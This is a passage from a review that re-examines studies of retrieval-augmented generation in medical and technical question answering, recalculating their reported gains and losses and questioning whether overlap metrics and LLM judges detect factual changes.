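*α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance*

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The alpha of 0.512 for factuality looks poor partly because nearly all the statements were true. If 93% were true, two people who labelled statements "true" and "false" at random in that proportion would disagree on 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or 13%, of them. An alpha of 0.512 would then mean that the experts disagreed on about 6%. That is decent agreement, but the experts disputed nearly as many statements as were false, and the share they disputed was larger than the effect of retrieval, which was under two points.

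Kim and colleagues reply that the same expert judged all four answers to a question, so a strict expert was equally strict with each. This accounts for differences in strictness, but experts could still make random mistakes, which are more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

### Losing the evidence on the way

Only 22% of the 16 passages retrieved per question were relevant, meaning they supported at least one must-have statement fully or in part. The share was 28% for patient questions and 15% for exam questions, whose long case descriptions seem to make the search less accurate. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered 33% of the must-have statements.

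GPT-4o cited 4.4 retrieved passages per answer, 1.8 of them relevant, and Llama cited 2.8, 1.2 of them relevant. Their precision was 41% and 43%, about twice the precision of citing passages at random. So the models can tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones to some extent, but GPT-4o cited only 49% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama only 28%.

Both models also cited sources that the search had not returned. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's citations and 38% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues looked for these sources online and could not find 13% of those cited by GPT-4o and 77% of those cited by Llama. The sources they could not find often had invented titles or authors.

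### How much worse the answers became

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these percentage falls are relative, but the counts show that they are in percentage points. Without retrieval, 136 of GPT-4o's 200 answers (68.0%) had no false statement. A fall of 6 percentage points is 12 answers, while a relative fall of 6% would be 8.16. Llama's error-free answers fell from 79 to 77.

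Kim and colleagues report no significance test for these falls. Llama's loss of two answers is clearly compatible with chance. Whether GPT-4o's net loss of 12 is significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If retrieval had spoiled 21 good answers and repaired 9 bad ones, the loss would be significant (p = 0.04), but if it had spoiled 36 and repaired 24, it would not be. The second case seems more likely because both models were set to write with some randomness, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without retrieval. The results are therefore good evidence against a large gain for GPT-4o, but only weak evidence of a real loss.

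The fall in error-free answers looks much worse than the fall in true statements because an answer contained about 20 statements on average, and a single false one keeps the whole answer from being error-free. If errors were independent, 67% of 20-statement answers would be error-free when 98% of statements were true, and 54% when 97% were true.

The paper's figures for GPT-4o's loss of completeness by question type, about 8% on patient questions and 3% on exam questions, are best ignored because they can't average out to either of the overall losses for GPT-4o in the table. They do average out to Llama's 5.4 points, so they may be Llama's figures, attributed to GPT-4o by mistake.

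The experts did not grade clarity or overall quality, so the study is evidence only about facts. The surgeons in the guideline experiment may have given higher grades because they expected retrieval to help, but such an expectation would not explain a loss in this study.

### What the passages did to the answers

Statements were most often true when the model cited a relevant passage:

| Source the model cited | GPT-4o: true statements | Llama: true statements |
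|---|---|---|
| Relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Source that the search had not returned | 96.4% | 85.0% |

Bad passages appear to hurt Llama more than GPT-4o. But questions with relevant passages may simply be easier. The completeness figures are more convincing, because they compare the same must-have statements with and without retrieval:

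| Share of must-have statements in the answer | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supported it and the model cited the passage | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| A passage supported it but the model didn't cite the passage | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| No passage supported it | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval worked as intended when the search found the fact and the model used it. But two-thirds of the must-have statements are in the last row, where Llama left out facts it had included when it answered from memory.

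The false statements often came from a passage that was correct in its own context. GPT-4o classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal without retrieval, but as abnormal when given a passage with an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to the case. It gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of Advil, probably because several retrieved studies had used that as their standard dose. A patient who asked how long this year's flu usually lasts got an answer about the length of the flu season. Llama answered a question about whether poison ivy is contagious with a description of the Batman villain Poison Ivy, because the search had returned pages about her.

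### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues tested two fixes. The first was a filter for irrelevant passages, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the experts' relevance labels. About 41% of the passages it kept were irrelevant, and it removed about a third of the relevant ones. The second fix was to rewrite the query. The model first answers the question without retrieval, explaining its reasoning, and the software then searches with that answer instead of the question. On one set of exam questions, this raised the share of passages that the filter accepted from 13% to 32%.

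They tried the repairs on five sets of multiple-choice questions. With 32 passages per question, Llama's scores were:

| | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Retrieval with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical part) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |

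The paper's headline gains for Llama, 12 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA, are measured against Llama with no retrieval. On MedMCQA, standard retrieval alone accounted for 9.2 of the 12 points. The repairs mattered more on MedQA, where they turned a loss of 3.6 points into a gain of 6.8.

With both repairs, GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve significantly on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%. All the headline gains are slightly overstated because each is the best result from testing six different numbers of passages.

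Switching to another search model helped less. Kim and colleagues replaced MedCPT with BM25 and with a newer embedding model, and none of the three was best on all five sets. *PubMed Reasoner* (2026) also supports refining the query. Standard retrieval did worse than the same GPT model alone, while a system that refined its PubMed searches did about 3% better than the model alone.

These results are all exam scores. The experts did not check the statements in the repaired answers, so we don't know whether the repairs make long answers more factually precise.

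### Why guideline questions came out differently

Retrieval made false claims much rarer with the German cancer guideline, where Vollmer and colleagues' search found the right reference for 92% of questions. Kim and colleagues' search found nothing relevant for 31%. These percentages measure different things, but in the gain formula a gap of this size in *s* could easily turn a gain into a loss. They don't explain why the searches performed so differently, or whether anything else contributed to the different results.

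The difference in results may come partly from the corpus. A single guideline contains no text on unrelated subjects, and it gives one recommendation where PubMed may have twenty studies with different doses. The source of the questions may also matter. Vollmer and colleagues took their gold answers from the guideline, so it was bound to contain them, whereas patients ask about whatever worries them, whether or not the corpus covers it. A third possible factor is base accuracy, which limits how much any document can add.

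Wang and Chen tested the effect of passage quality directly in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (2026). They gave GPT-5 about 8,500 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of systematic reviews. GPT-5 got 67.8% right without documents, 75.2% with the top three abstracts from a PubMed search, and more than 90% with the abstract used to write the question. Random abstracts lowered its score only slightly. The model and the questions stayed the same, so the passages must account for the differences. Retrieval from a broad corpus can evidently still help, but the PubMed search produced only about a third of the gain from the right abstract.

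Retrieval from a narrower corpus can also lower accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* used about 70,000 documents on eye care to answer 100 questions from the public. With retrieval, the accuracy grades given by health professionals fell from 3.52 to 3.23 (p = 0.035). Completeness grades fell from 3.47 to 3.27, which was not significant. However, most of the documents were research abstracts, and only 24 were practice guidelines.

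In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) gave two models passages only from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines. One model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Kim and colleagues also tested. The questions covered basic facts about HIV and cases adapted from licensing exams, so they were not written to match the guidelines. Retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores. Even on questions that the guidelines did answer, Llama improved on the complex ones but did worse on the simple ones. On a set of guideline questions in *RAG-X* (2026), however, the same Llama model reached its best accuracy, 71%, with retrieval.

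This suggests that how well the documents match the questions matters more than how authoritative the documents are, but the comparison is across studies that used different graders and search methods. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would use one guideline and one model to compare questions drawn from the guideline with questions that patients asked on their own.

A model's accuracy without retrieval (its base accuracy) doesn't fully explain whether retrieval helps. High base accuracy could explain why GPT-4o gained nothing significant on exams where it already scored near the maximum. But Llama lost accuracy too, although only 39.5% of its answers were free of errors without retrieval. If room for improvement were enough, Llama should have gained a lot, as the weaker models did with the cancer guideline. No one has varied base accuracy on the same questions and passages except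 by switching models, which also changes how well the model uses the passages.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, and no study appears to have repeated the statement-by-statement check with newer models. The closest recent work on open medical questions found a large gain. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 639 questions based on published reports of unusual patients, for whom standard guidelines offer no clear next step. Details such as the patient's age were changed so that the questions didn't exactly match the reports, and physicians checked the edited questions. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and up to about 82% with retrieval from a corpus of 53,617 case reports.

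That corpus is much broader than a single guideline, and GPT-5.2 is much stronger than either model Kim and colleagues tested. As in the guideline study, the corpus contained the report that each question was based on. The cases were also rare enough that the model often didn't know the answer.

Lee and colleagues scored only whether an answer's main recommendation matched the report, so an answer could pass with false statements in it. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, was also the judge, although physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of 100 verdicts. Some errors remained even when the researchers gave the models the right report directly. For GPT-5.2 and three other leading models, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one asked, such as adding treatments to the one the report described.

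GPT-5's small loss with random abstracts in Wang and Chen's experiment may mean that newer models are better at ignoring useless passages, but random abstracts are easy to ignore. The passage that misled GPT-4o about prolactin discussed the right hormone and gave a plausible limit. A test of newer models would need passages like that one.

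## Large benchmark comparisons scored by text overlap and multiple choice

Kim and colleagues needed 80,502 expert judgements to compare answers to 200 questions. Automatic scoring takes much less work, so other researchers have compared models with and without retrieval on thousands of questions, using multiple choice or overlap with a gold answer. Their results range from large gains to clear losses, and much of the disagreement comes from their choice of questions and gold answers.

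### Where the 18% in MIRAGE came from

The best-known early result is from MIRAGE, a set of 7,663 medical multiple-choice questions that Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They gave six models 32 passages per question from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and StatPearls, and compared the results with those of the same models reasoning step by step without documents. The search used only the question, not the answer options, because a real user wouldn't supply options.

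Retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18%, a figure that later papers often repeat. It is a relative gain, for GPT-3.5, whose average rose by 10.9 percentage points. MIRAGE combines three sets of exam questions with two sets of yes-or-no questions about research findings (one also allows "maybe"), and the two kinds gave very different results:

| | Three exam sets | Two research sets | Average of all five |
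|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1% → 78.9% | 62.0% → 81.6% | 73.4% → 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% → 66.7% | 55.1% → 78.8% | 60.7% → 71.6% |
| Mixtral | 64.8% → 64.1% | 56.4% → 77.6% | 61.4% → 69.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.3% → 47.5% | 51.7% → 62.2% | 50.2% → 53.4% |
| Meditron 70B | 54.5% → 55.9% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 57.0% → 60.2% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 47.7% → 47.8% | 59.5% → 60.6% | 52.4% → 52.9% |

The research sets account for 87% of GPT-3.5's gain. GPT-4 scored lower with retrieval on all three exam sets, but only the drop on MedMCQA, from 69.9% to 66.7%, is clearly larger than chance variation.

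The average also gives each set equal weight, so the 500 questions in PubMedQA count as much as the 4,183 in MedMCQA. If every question counted equally, GPT-3.5's gain would shrink from 10.9 points to 5.5, and GPT-4's from 6.5 points to 0.4.

Retrieval helped so much on the research sets because their questions come from papers in PubMed, and the corpus contained the PubMed abstracts. Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with one source at a time. With keyword search over PubMed alone, its score on PubMedQA rose from 36% to 66%. With the same search over StatPearls, it fell to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Exam scores changed by less than 1.5 points with either source.

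### Five open models on ten datasets

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that medical retrieval brings large gains. The study tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten datasets, seven open-ended and three multiple-choice. It combined four search methods with four corpora: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers posts, and HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies. Each model received five documents per question.

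Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that retrieval brings only small and inconsistent improvements, usually within one or two points. For open answers, their main score is ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results with PubMed, the corpus with the best average for all five models:

| | BioASQ | Average of the other six sets | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.65 → 27.43 | 11.63 → 12.04 | 13.06 → 14.24 |
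| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.93 → 28.98 | 12.94 → 12.28 | 14.22 → 14.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.55 → 26.55 | 12.15 → 12.42 | 13.64 → 14.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.95 → 23.93 | 11.57 → 11.83 | 12.91 → 13.56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.22 → 24.52 | 12.11 → 12.14 | 13.56 → 13.91 |

Llama 8B has the largest average gain, 1.18 points, and 70% of that gain comes from BioASQ. Experts wrote BioASQ's gold answers from PubMed papers, so the corpus again matches the questions. All five models improved on BioASQ, but this part of the test has only 80 questions.

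Even a gain of 1.18 is probably too high for a typical search method. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe 14.24 as an average over the four methods, but their results for each method with the same model and corpus range from 13.17 to 14.10, so the average can't be 14.24. The published figure may instead combine the best method's score on each dataset. The plain average of the four is 13.69, which would make the gain 0.63.

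Such gains look larger when compared with the differences between models. Without retrieval, the best and worst of the five models are only 1.31 points apart. Qwen 7B with PubMed passages scored 13.56, the same as Qwen 72B without them. By this measure, retrieval raised the score as much as a tenfold increase in model size, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the choice of model matters far more than retrieval.

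### What ROUGE-L could have missed

A rise of less than one point on ROUGE-L can accompany a large factual improvement. Gold answers in MASH-QA, one of the seven sets, average 67 words. If a model's answer has 200 words, the F1 version of ROUGE-L is twice the length of the longest shared word sequence, divided by the combined word count of 267. Replacing a wrong dose with the right one adds one word to that sequence and raises the score by 2/267, or 0.75 points. Retrieval could therefore correct the decisive figure in every answer and still produce a gain that Nourbakhsh and colleagues would call small.

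Retrieval could also produce a gain of that size without correcting anything, since copied phrases raise the score too. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect this, but consider it a minor limitation because they only want to compare systems. It is a serious limitation for a claim about whether retrieval helps people get correct medical answers.

The results give reasons to doubt that ROUGE-L tracks medical knowledge. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B scored slightly higher than Qwen 72B on open answers (13.64 against 13.56), but answered fewer exam questions correctly (75.7% against 85.6%). Mistral's open answers also scored almost the same when it retrieved posts from Yahoo Answers (14.32) as when it retrieved from 16 million research abstracts (14.44). Either the model made little use of the documents, or ROUGE-L barely reflected the difference in their content.

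One of the seven sets, MeQSum, may not contain answers. It pairs patients' questions with shorter versions written by medical experts. If these shorter questions served as the gold answers, the test measured how closely a model's answer resembles a question. That would explain why every model had its lowest score there, between 5 and 6, and it would make Llama 8B's rise from 5.82 to 7.04 meaningless.

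With PubMed passages, Llama 70B's average overlap scores rose on ROUGE-L, ROUGE-2 and BLEU but fell on ROUGE-1, BERTScore and METEOR. METEOR, which gives most of its weight to recall, changed the most, from 18.92 to 17.03. Shorter answers could produce this pattern.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also report two different sizes for the change in BERTScore. Their introduction gives 61.72 → 62.88 for Llama 8B and 61.28 → 63.23 for Qwen 7B as examples of the general gap between no retrieval and the best retrieval setting. The appendix shows that both pairs are results on BioASQ alone:

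| | BioASQ only | Average of all seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.72 → 62.88 (+1.16) | 52.47 → 52.85 (+0.38) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.28 → 63.23 (+1.95) | 52.16 → 53.02 (+0.86) |

The averages are the right figures for a claim about all the open questions, and they make the change look even smaller. However, Qwen's 0.86 exceeds the 0.7 limit that the appendix gives for all five models. Nourbakhsh and colleagues infer that retrieval hardly changes the meaning of the answers, but BERTScore can miss a wrong dose, so a stable score doesn't show that the facts stayed the same.

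### Lower scores on exam questions

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't have this problem, because each answer is simply right or wrong. Here the case against retrieval is stronger. In the published results by corpus, accuracy fell in 18 of 20 combinations of model and corpus. Averages over all 16 combinations of search method and corpus are lower still:

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval, published range by corpus | With retrieval, average of all 16 combinations |
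|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% | 83.3% |

Retrieval lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points on average, but some of the starting scores look suspiciously high. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA in this study but 52.8% in Kim and colleagues' study. Retrieval from PubMed lowered its score to 75.9% in this study, while retrieval raised it to 62.0% in Kim and colleagues' study. Llama 8B's starting score on MedQA, 83.8%, equals GPT-4's score in MIRAGE on the same 1,273 questions.

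Even if a newer small model has caught up with GPT-4, that wouldn't explain the 28-point gap between two tests of the same model. The tests used different samples and prompts, and perhaps different methods of extracting the chosen option from the text. Until someone finds the cause, it is hard to tell whether retrieval harmed Llama's medical answers or an inflated baseline made it look that way.

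Formatting may account for part of the loss. In tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 82.9% with one worked example in the prompt to 10.1% with ten. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Retrieved passages also lengthen the prompt and could cause a milder form of the same failure.

Another result is hard to explain by the content of the documents. Llama 70B scored 89.1% on MedQA without retrieval, 81.1% with medical textbooks and 91.7% with Yahoo Answers. With 1,273 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than ten points between the two corpora. Anonymous posts seem unlikely to be so much more useful than textbooks for a medical licensing exam.

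### Can the models use the right passage?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues blame the losses less on poor search than on the models' limited ability to use evidence. To test this, they selected 100 PubMedQA questions for which an LLM judge found that every search method had returned enough information for a correct answer. They then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. With BM25 search, the results were:

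| | No documents | Relevant documents | Relevant and 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The Qwen models gained nothing from relevant documents, which supports the paper's explanation, but the Llama models gained 17 and 25 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they did not directly measure how the models used the evidence.

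The collapse with unrelated documents may not apply to other models. The five models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. In MIRAGE, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral each received 32 passages per question, many presumably irrelevant, and still gained more than 30 points on PubMedQA. Wang and Chen found that random abstracts lowered GPT-5's accuracy only slightly.

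MIRAGE and the newer study also differ on how much it helps to retrieve more passages. In MIRAGE, each doubling of the number of passages raised accuracy by about the same amount. In the newer study, ROUGE-L changed by less than 0.2 points between 5 and 50 documents. The extra documents may have been useless, or ROUGE-L may be a poor way to detect their effect.

### The source of the gold answers

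Retrieval can lower overlap scores on consumer health questions. In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on questions about diabetes, digestive diseases and kidney diseases. The base models consistently scored higher than the retrieval versions on BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore.

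Poor search is one likely reason. Only 15% of the top five passages were relevant, which is fewer than one per question on average. Another reason may be that the gold answers come from public websites of the US National Institutes of Health, which the models may well have seen in training. A base model could then reproduce some of the official wording from memory, while a model with retrieval would use wording from other documents and lose overlap without becoming less accurate.

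Fensore and colleagues also assessed the answers qualitatively, using an LLM judge and clinical validation, and the base models again did better. Retrieval was competitive on two criteria, agreement with the scientific consensus and avoidance of harm. These criteria are closer to factual accuracy than any overlap score, so the factual loss was probably smaller than the overlap scores suggest, though the study offers no evidence of a factual gain.

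Health professionals found similarly mixed results in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, the eye-care study. Retrieval lowered accuracy, but their grade for how well the answers cited evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48.

*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) scored answers to 150 health questions for correctness instead of text overlap. Language models answered about 80% correctly, and retrieval improved the accuracy of smaller models by up to 30%. Fensore and colleagues used different questions and documents, so the scoring may not explain the better result.

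*Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Baseline LLMs* (Kozhipuram, Shailendra and Kadel, *Information*, 2025) reports very large gains in text overlap. The researchers gave four small models passages from a nutrition textbook. ROUGE-L rose by 28% for Mistral 7B, 31% for TinyLlama and 145% for Llama 3.1 8B, while BLEU more than tripled for Llama 3.1 8B. BERTScore rose only modestly.

Kozhipuram and colleagues also wrote the gold answers from passages in that textbook, so copying alone could raise the scores. They note that the models reused phrases almost word for word, and that retrieval improved the phrasing more than the meaning. They still conclude that retrieval reduces the risk of hallucination, although no person graded the answers and none of the scores is based on checking individual claims.

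The sample is also small, because the study's 968 outputs came from only 11 questions, which each of eight systems answered 11 times. Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how the model would do on other questions. If most of the variation lies between questions, confidence intervals that treat each system's 121 outputs as independent are about 3.3 (√11) times too narrow.

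This study and Nourbakhsh and colleagues' both tested Llama 3.1 8B, so its gains are easy to compare. ROUGE-L rose by 145% when the gold answers came from the retrieved textbook, 27% on BioASQ, whose gold answers draw on PubMed papers, and about 4% on the other six sets with the same PubMed corpus. The gain was smaller when the gold answers were less closely connected to the corpus. Some of the gain must come from having the right document, but overlap scores can't separate that benefit from copied wording.

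Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tried to score meaning directly in *MedMeta*. Seven models wrote conclusions for 81 published medical meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier studies. Three LLM judges compared each conclusion with the original and scored it from 0 to 5, and their scores correlated well with those of human experts (up to 0.81). With ten documents per search query, every model scored higher than when it reasoned from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2.90 to 3.17 and Gemma 27B from 1.77 to 2.31.

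The design favoured retrieval because the corpus contained all the underlying studies and Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a model could infer from the abstracts. They also reversed the factual claims in the abstracts to test whether the models would detect the change. None did, and scores fell to about 1, well below the same models' scores without documents.

### Frontier models with search on and off

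AI laboratories can run this comparison on their own strongest models, and a few of their results use claim-level checks. *OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares models with web browsing switched on and off. The prompts come from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or particular people, places and things, and from FActScore's biographies. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The percentages are the shares of claims with errors, first without browsing and then with it:

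| | GPT-5 (thinking version) | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact: concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% |
| LongFact: people, places and things | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% |

Browsing raised the factual precision of biographies from roughly 96% to 99% for GPT-5 and from 76% to 94% for o3, removing about three-quarters of each model's errors. This is a much clearer factual gain than any overlap score has shown. Using GPT-5 instead of o3 helped even more than browsing, since GPT-5 made fewer errors without browsing than o3 did with it.

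The grader may favour browsing somewhat, since it searches the same web as the models and could accept an error that it and a model both found on the same page. With browsing on, it rejected at most 1% of GPT-5's claims, so it can't have rejected many true ones, but it may have missed false ones. OpenAI found that a different grader, which it used on real ChatGPT prompts, agreed with human judgements 75% of the time.

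These results concern general knowledge and the open web, so they don't show what a clinical or legal corpus would add. They also include no completeness or clarity scores for the same answers, so it's unclear whether browsing made the answers shorter or harder to read. OpenAI seems not to have repeated the comparison for GPT-6. The only hallucination test listed in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses cases that users had flagged, as does the only one listed in the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

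## Studies that test the metrics themselves

Claim-by-claim checks showed clear gains from browsing in OpenAI's models, while most of the near-zero results for medical retrieval came from ROUGE-L. Those studies used different models, questions and documents, so we can't determine from them whether ROUGE-L would have missed the gains that OpenAI measured. To test that, researchers would need to score the same answers in several ways.

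### Four grades for the same answers

*Large language models in materials science* (Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested the metrics with 20 questions about making graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered each question with and without passages from 300 research papers. An expert drafted the gold answers without access to these papers, and two others reviewed them until all three agreed. Copying wording from the passages should therefore have raised scores for retrieval less than in studies that took their gold answers from the corpus.

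Nine specialists graded the answers from 0 to 10, three specialists per answer, without knowing which system had written them. GPT-4o was the LLM judge and received the same instructions. Cho and colleagues also computed BERTScore and the factual correctness score in RAGAS, the software that developed from Es and colleagues' work, and converted both to the same scale.

| | Gemini: effect of retrieval | Qwen: effect of retrieval |
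|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.55 (6.37 → 6.92) | +1.00 (5.68 → 6.68) |
| RAGAS | +0.52 | +1.03 |
| LLM judge | Lower with retrieval | Almost no change |

The judge's average grade of 6.00 was the closest to the experts' 6.41, but the judge did not detect the improvement. RAGAS averaged 3.76, yet it showed gains of nearly the right size. A metric can therefore match experts' grades well overall and still be useless for measuring the effect of retrieval. The judge had the gold answers, so a missing reference can't explain its failure. In Vollmer and colleagues' guideline experiment, a newer judge detected the gains.

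The experts' overall grade also went up, so this is not a case of better facts with unchanged quality. Their instructions emphasised agreement with the gold answer, and nobody graded clarity separately.

The RAGAS result also doesn't measure factual precision, because Cho and colleagues ran the score in its recall mode, which measures completeness. A response would therefore score higher after adding three correct facts and four false ones. Cho and colleagues ran BERTScore in recall mode too.

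The article reports no significance test or confidence interval for any of the gains, which matters with only 20 questions. The experts' grades had a standard deviation of 1.89. Assuming the same standard deviation for each system with and without retrieval, Qwen's gain would be significant if its two sets of grades had a correlation above about 0.36 across questions. Gemini's gain would need a correlation above about 0.81, which is a lot to expect from averages of three raters' grades.

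The close match between RAGAS and the experts must also be partly luck. RAGAS scores varied even more, with a standard deviation of 2.38. If scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each RAGAS gain would be about 0.53 points, yet both gains were within 0.03 points of the experts' figures.

Cho and colleagues reject BERTScore mainly because its values barely varied, with most between 5.19 and 6.59. But a narrow range doesn't prove that the gain didn't show up in the score. Relative to each measure's spread, a rise of 0.2 in BERTScore would be as large as the 0.55 rise in expert ratings for Gemini.

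The RAGAS score for how well the retrieved passages covered the gold answer averaged 3.9 out of 10, partly because the search failed on some questions. But on one question the score was zero even though the search returned correct and relevant text, apparently because the software did not match the technical terms. On another question, the error came from the model. Qwen received the same passages as Gemini but scored 1.7 for factual correctness, compared with Gemini's 8.0, and its reasoning was unfaithful.

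### A fluent description of the wrong device

Metrics disagreed much more sharply in an electronics study, *Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation* (Oestreich, Bley and colleagues, 2026). Models received a short request for a device, such as a signal analyser, and had to write a full project description. GPT-4o had written the gold descriptions, which averaged 848 tokens, from manufacturers' texts. The same texts supplied the relevant passages for retrieval.

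TriFEX, a checking method, turns each claim into a triple such as (regulator, maximum current, 5 A). It then looks for support in the gold description, the user's request and the retrieved passages. People who checked its output found that 97% of the extracted triples were faithful to their source, but only about 80% of its decisions about where a claim came from were right.

Oestreich and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy had seen only relevant passages in training. They then gave it passages about randomly chosen other devices and compared it with the original model, which received the same passages:

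| | Change from base to fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +3.8 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.6 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 |
| Precision against the gold description | −19.1 |
| Completeness | −39.2 |
| F1 of the two | −27.5 |

Training raised the model's ROUGE-1 score but lowered its claim-level F1 from 59.1 to 31.7. The passages supported 39% of its claims, compared with 9% of the base model's. The model had evidently learned to rely on whatever passages it received, and it had also learned the style of the gold descriptions. Oestreich and colleagues suggest that this similarity in style kept ROUGE from detecting the invented content.

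This comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning, since both models had the same passages. It shows that overlap scores can miss a large loss of factual accuracy in a specialised field, but not that they miss the usual effect of retrieval. The same fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 64.9 without passages, so adding irrelevant ones halved its score. The paper reports ROUGE and BERTScore only as differences between the fine-tuned and base models, so it is unclear whether those scores also fell when the passages were added.

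The base models show what retrieval did without fine-tuning:

| Passages | 7B: precision | 7B: completeness | 72B: precision | 72B: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.64 | 75.33 | 50.21 | 91.75 |
| Relevant | 54.09 | 74.25 | 53.61 | 91.42 |
| Mixed | 53.25 | 74.33 | 51.15 | 88.33 |
| Irrelevant | 50.63 | 71.09 | 48.34 | 90.01 |

Relevant passages raised the 7B model's precision by about 2.5 points and lowered its completeness by about 1. The larger model gained 3.4 points of precision and lost 0.3 of completeness. When Oestreich and colleagues repeated the 7B test five times, the scores had standard deviations of roughly 0.4 to 1.5 points, depending on the metric. The 7B model's precision gain could therefore be much larger than this variation or only slightly larger.

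The gains were this small partly because the user's request already contained many of the facts. Without any passages, the request alone supported 39% of the 7B model's claims.

The way TriFEX measures precision may be another reason. With relevant passages, 57.3% of the 7B model's claims had support in the request or the passages, but only 32.1% had this support and also matched the gold description. About 44% of the supported claims therefore counted as errors. Some of these were probably true details, such as the name of a chip, that the gold description omitted because GPT-4o was told to make it independent of any manufacturer.

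*CanLegalRAGBench*, a test on Canadian case law, offers a rare look at what such "errors" contain. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) took 25 claims by a Qwen model that the checker had marked as unsupported by the gold answer, and sorted them by hand:

| Type of claim | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Answered a different question | 8 |
| Too detailed | 6 |
| Irrelevant | 6 |
| Invented, with no support in the retrieved documents | 2 |
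| In the gold answer after all | 2 |
| Relevant, but missing from the gold answer | 1 |

Only two of the 25 were hallucinations. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 26%, but most of the lost precision came from rambling. If retrieval makes a model more concise, its precision against a gold answer will rise even if it makes just as many false statements.

### Korean complaints and a divorce

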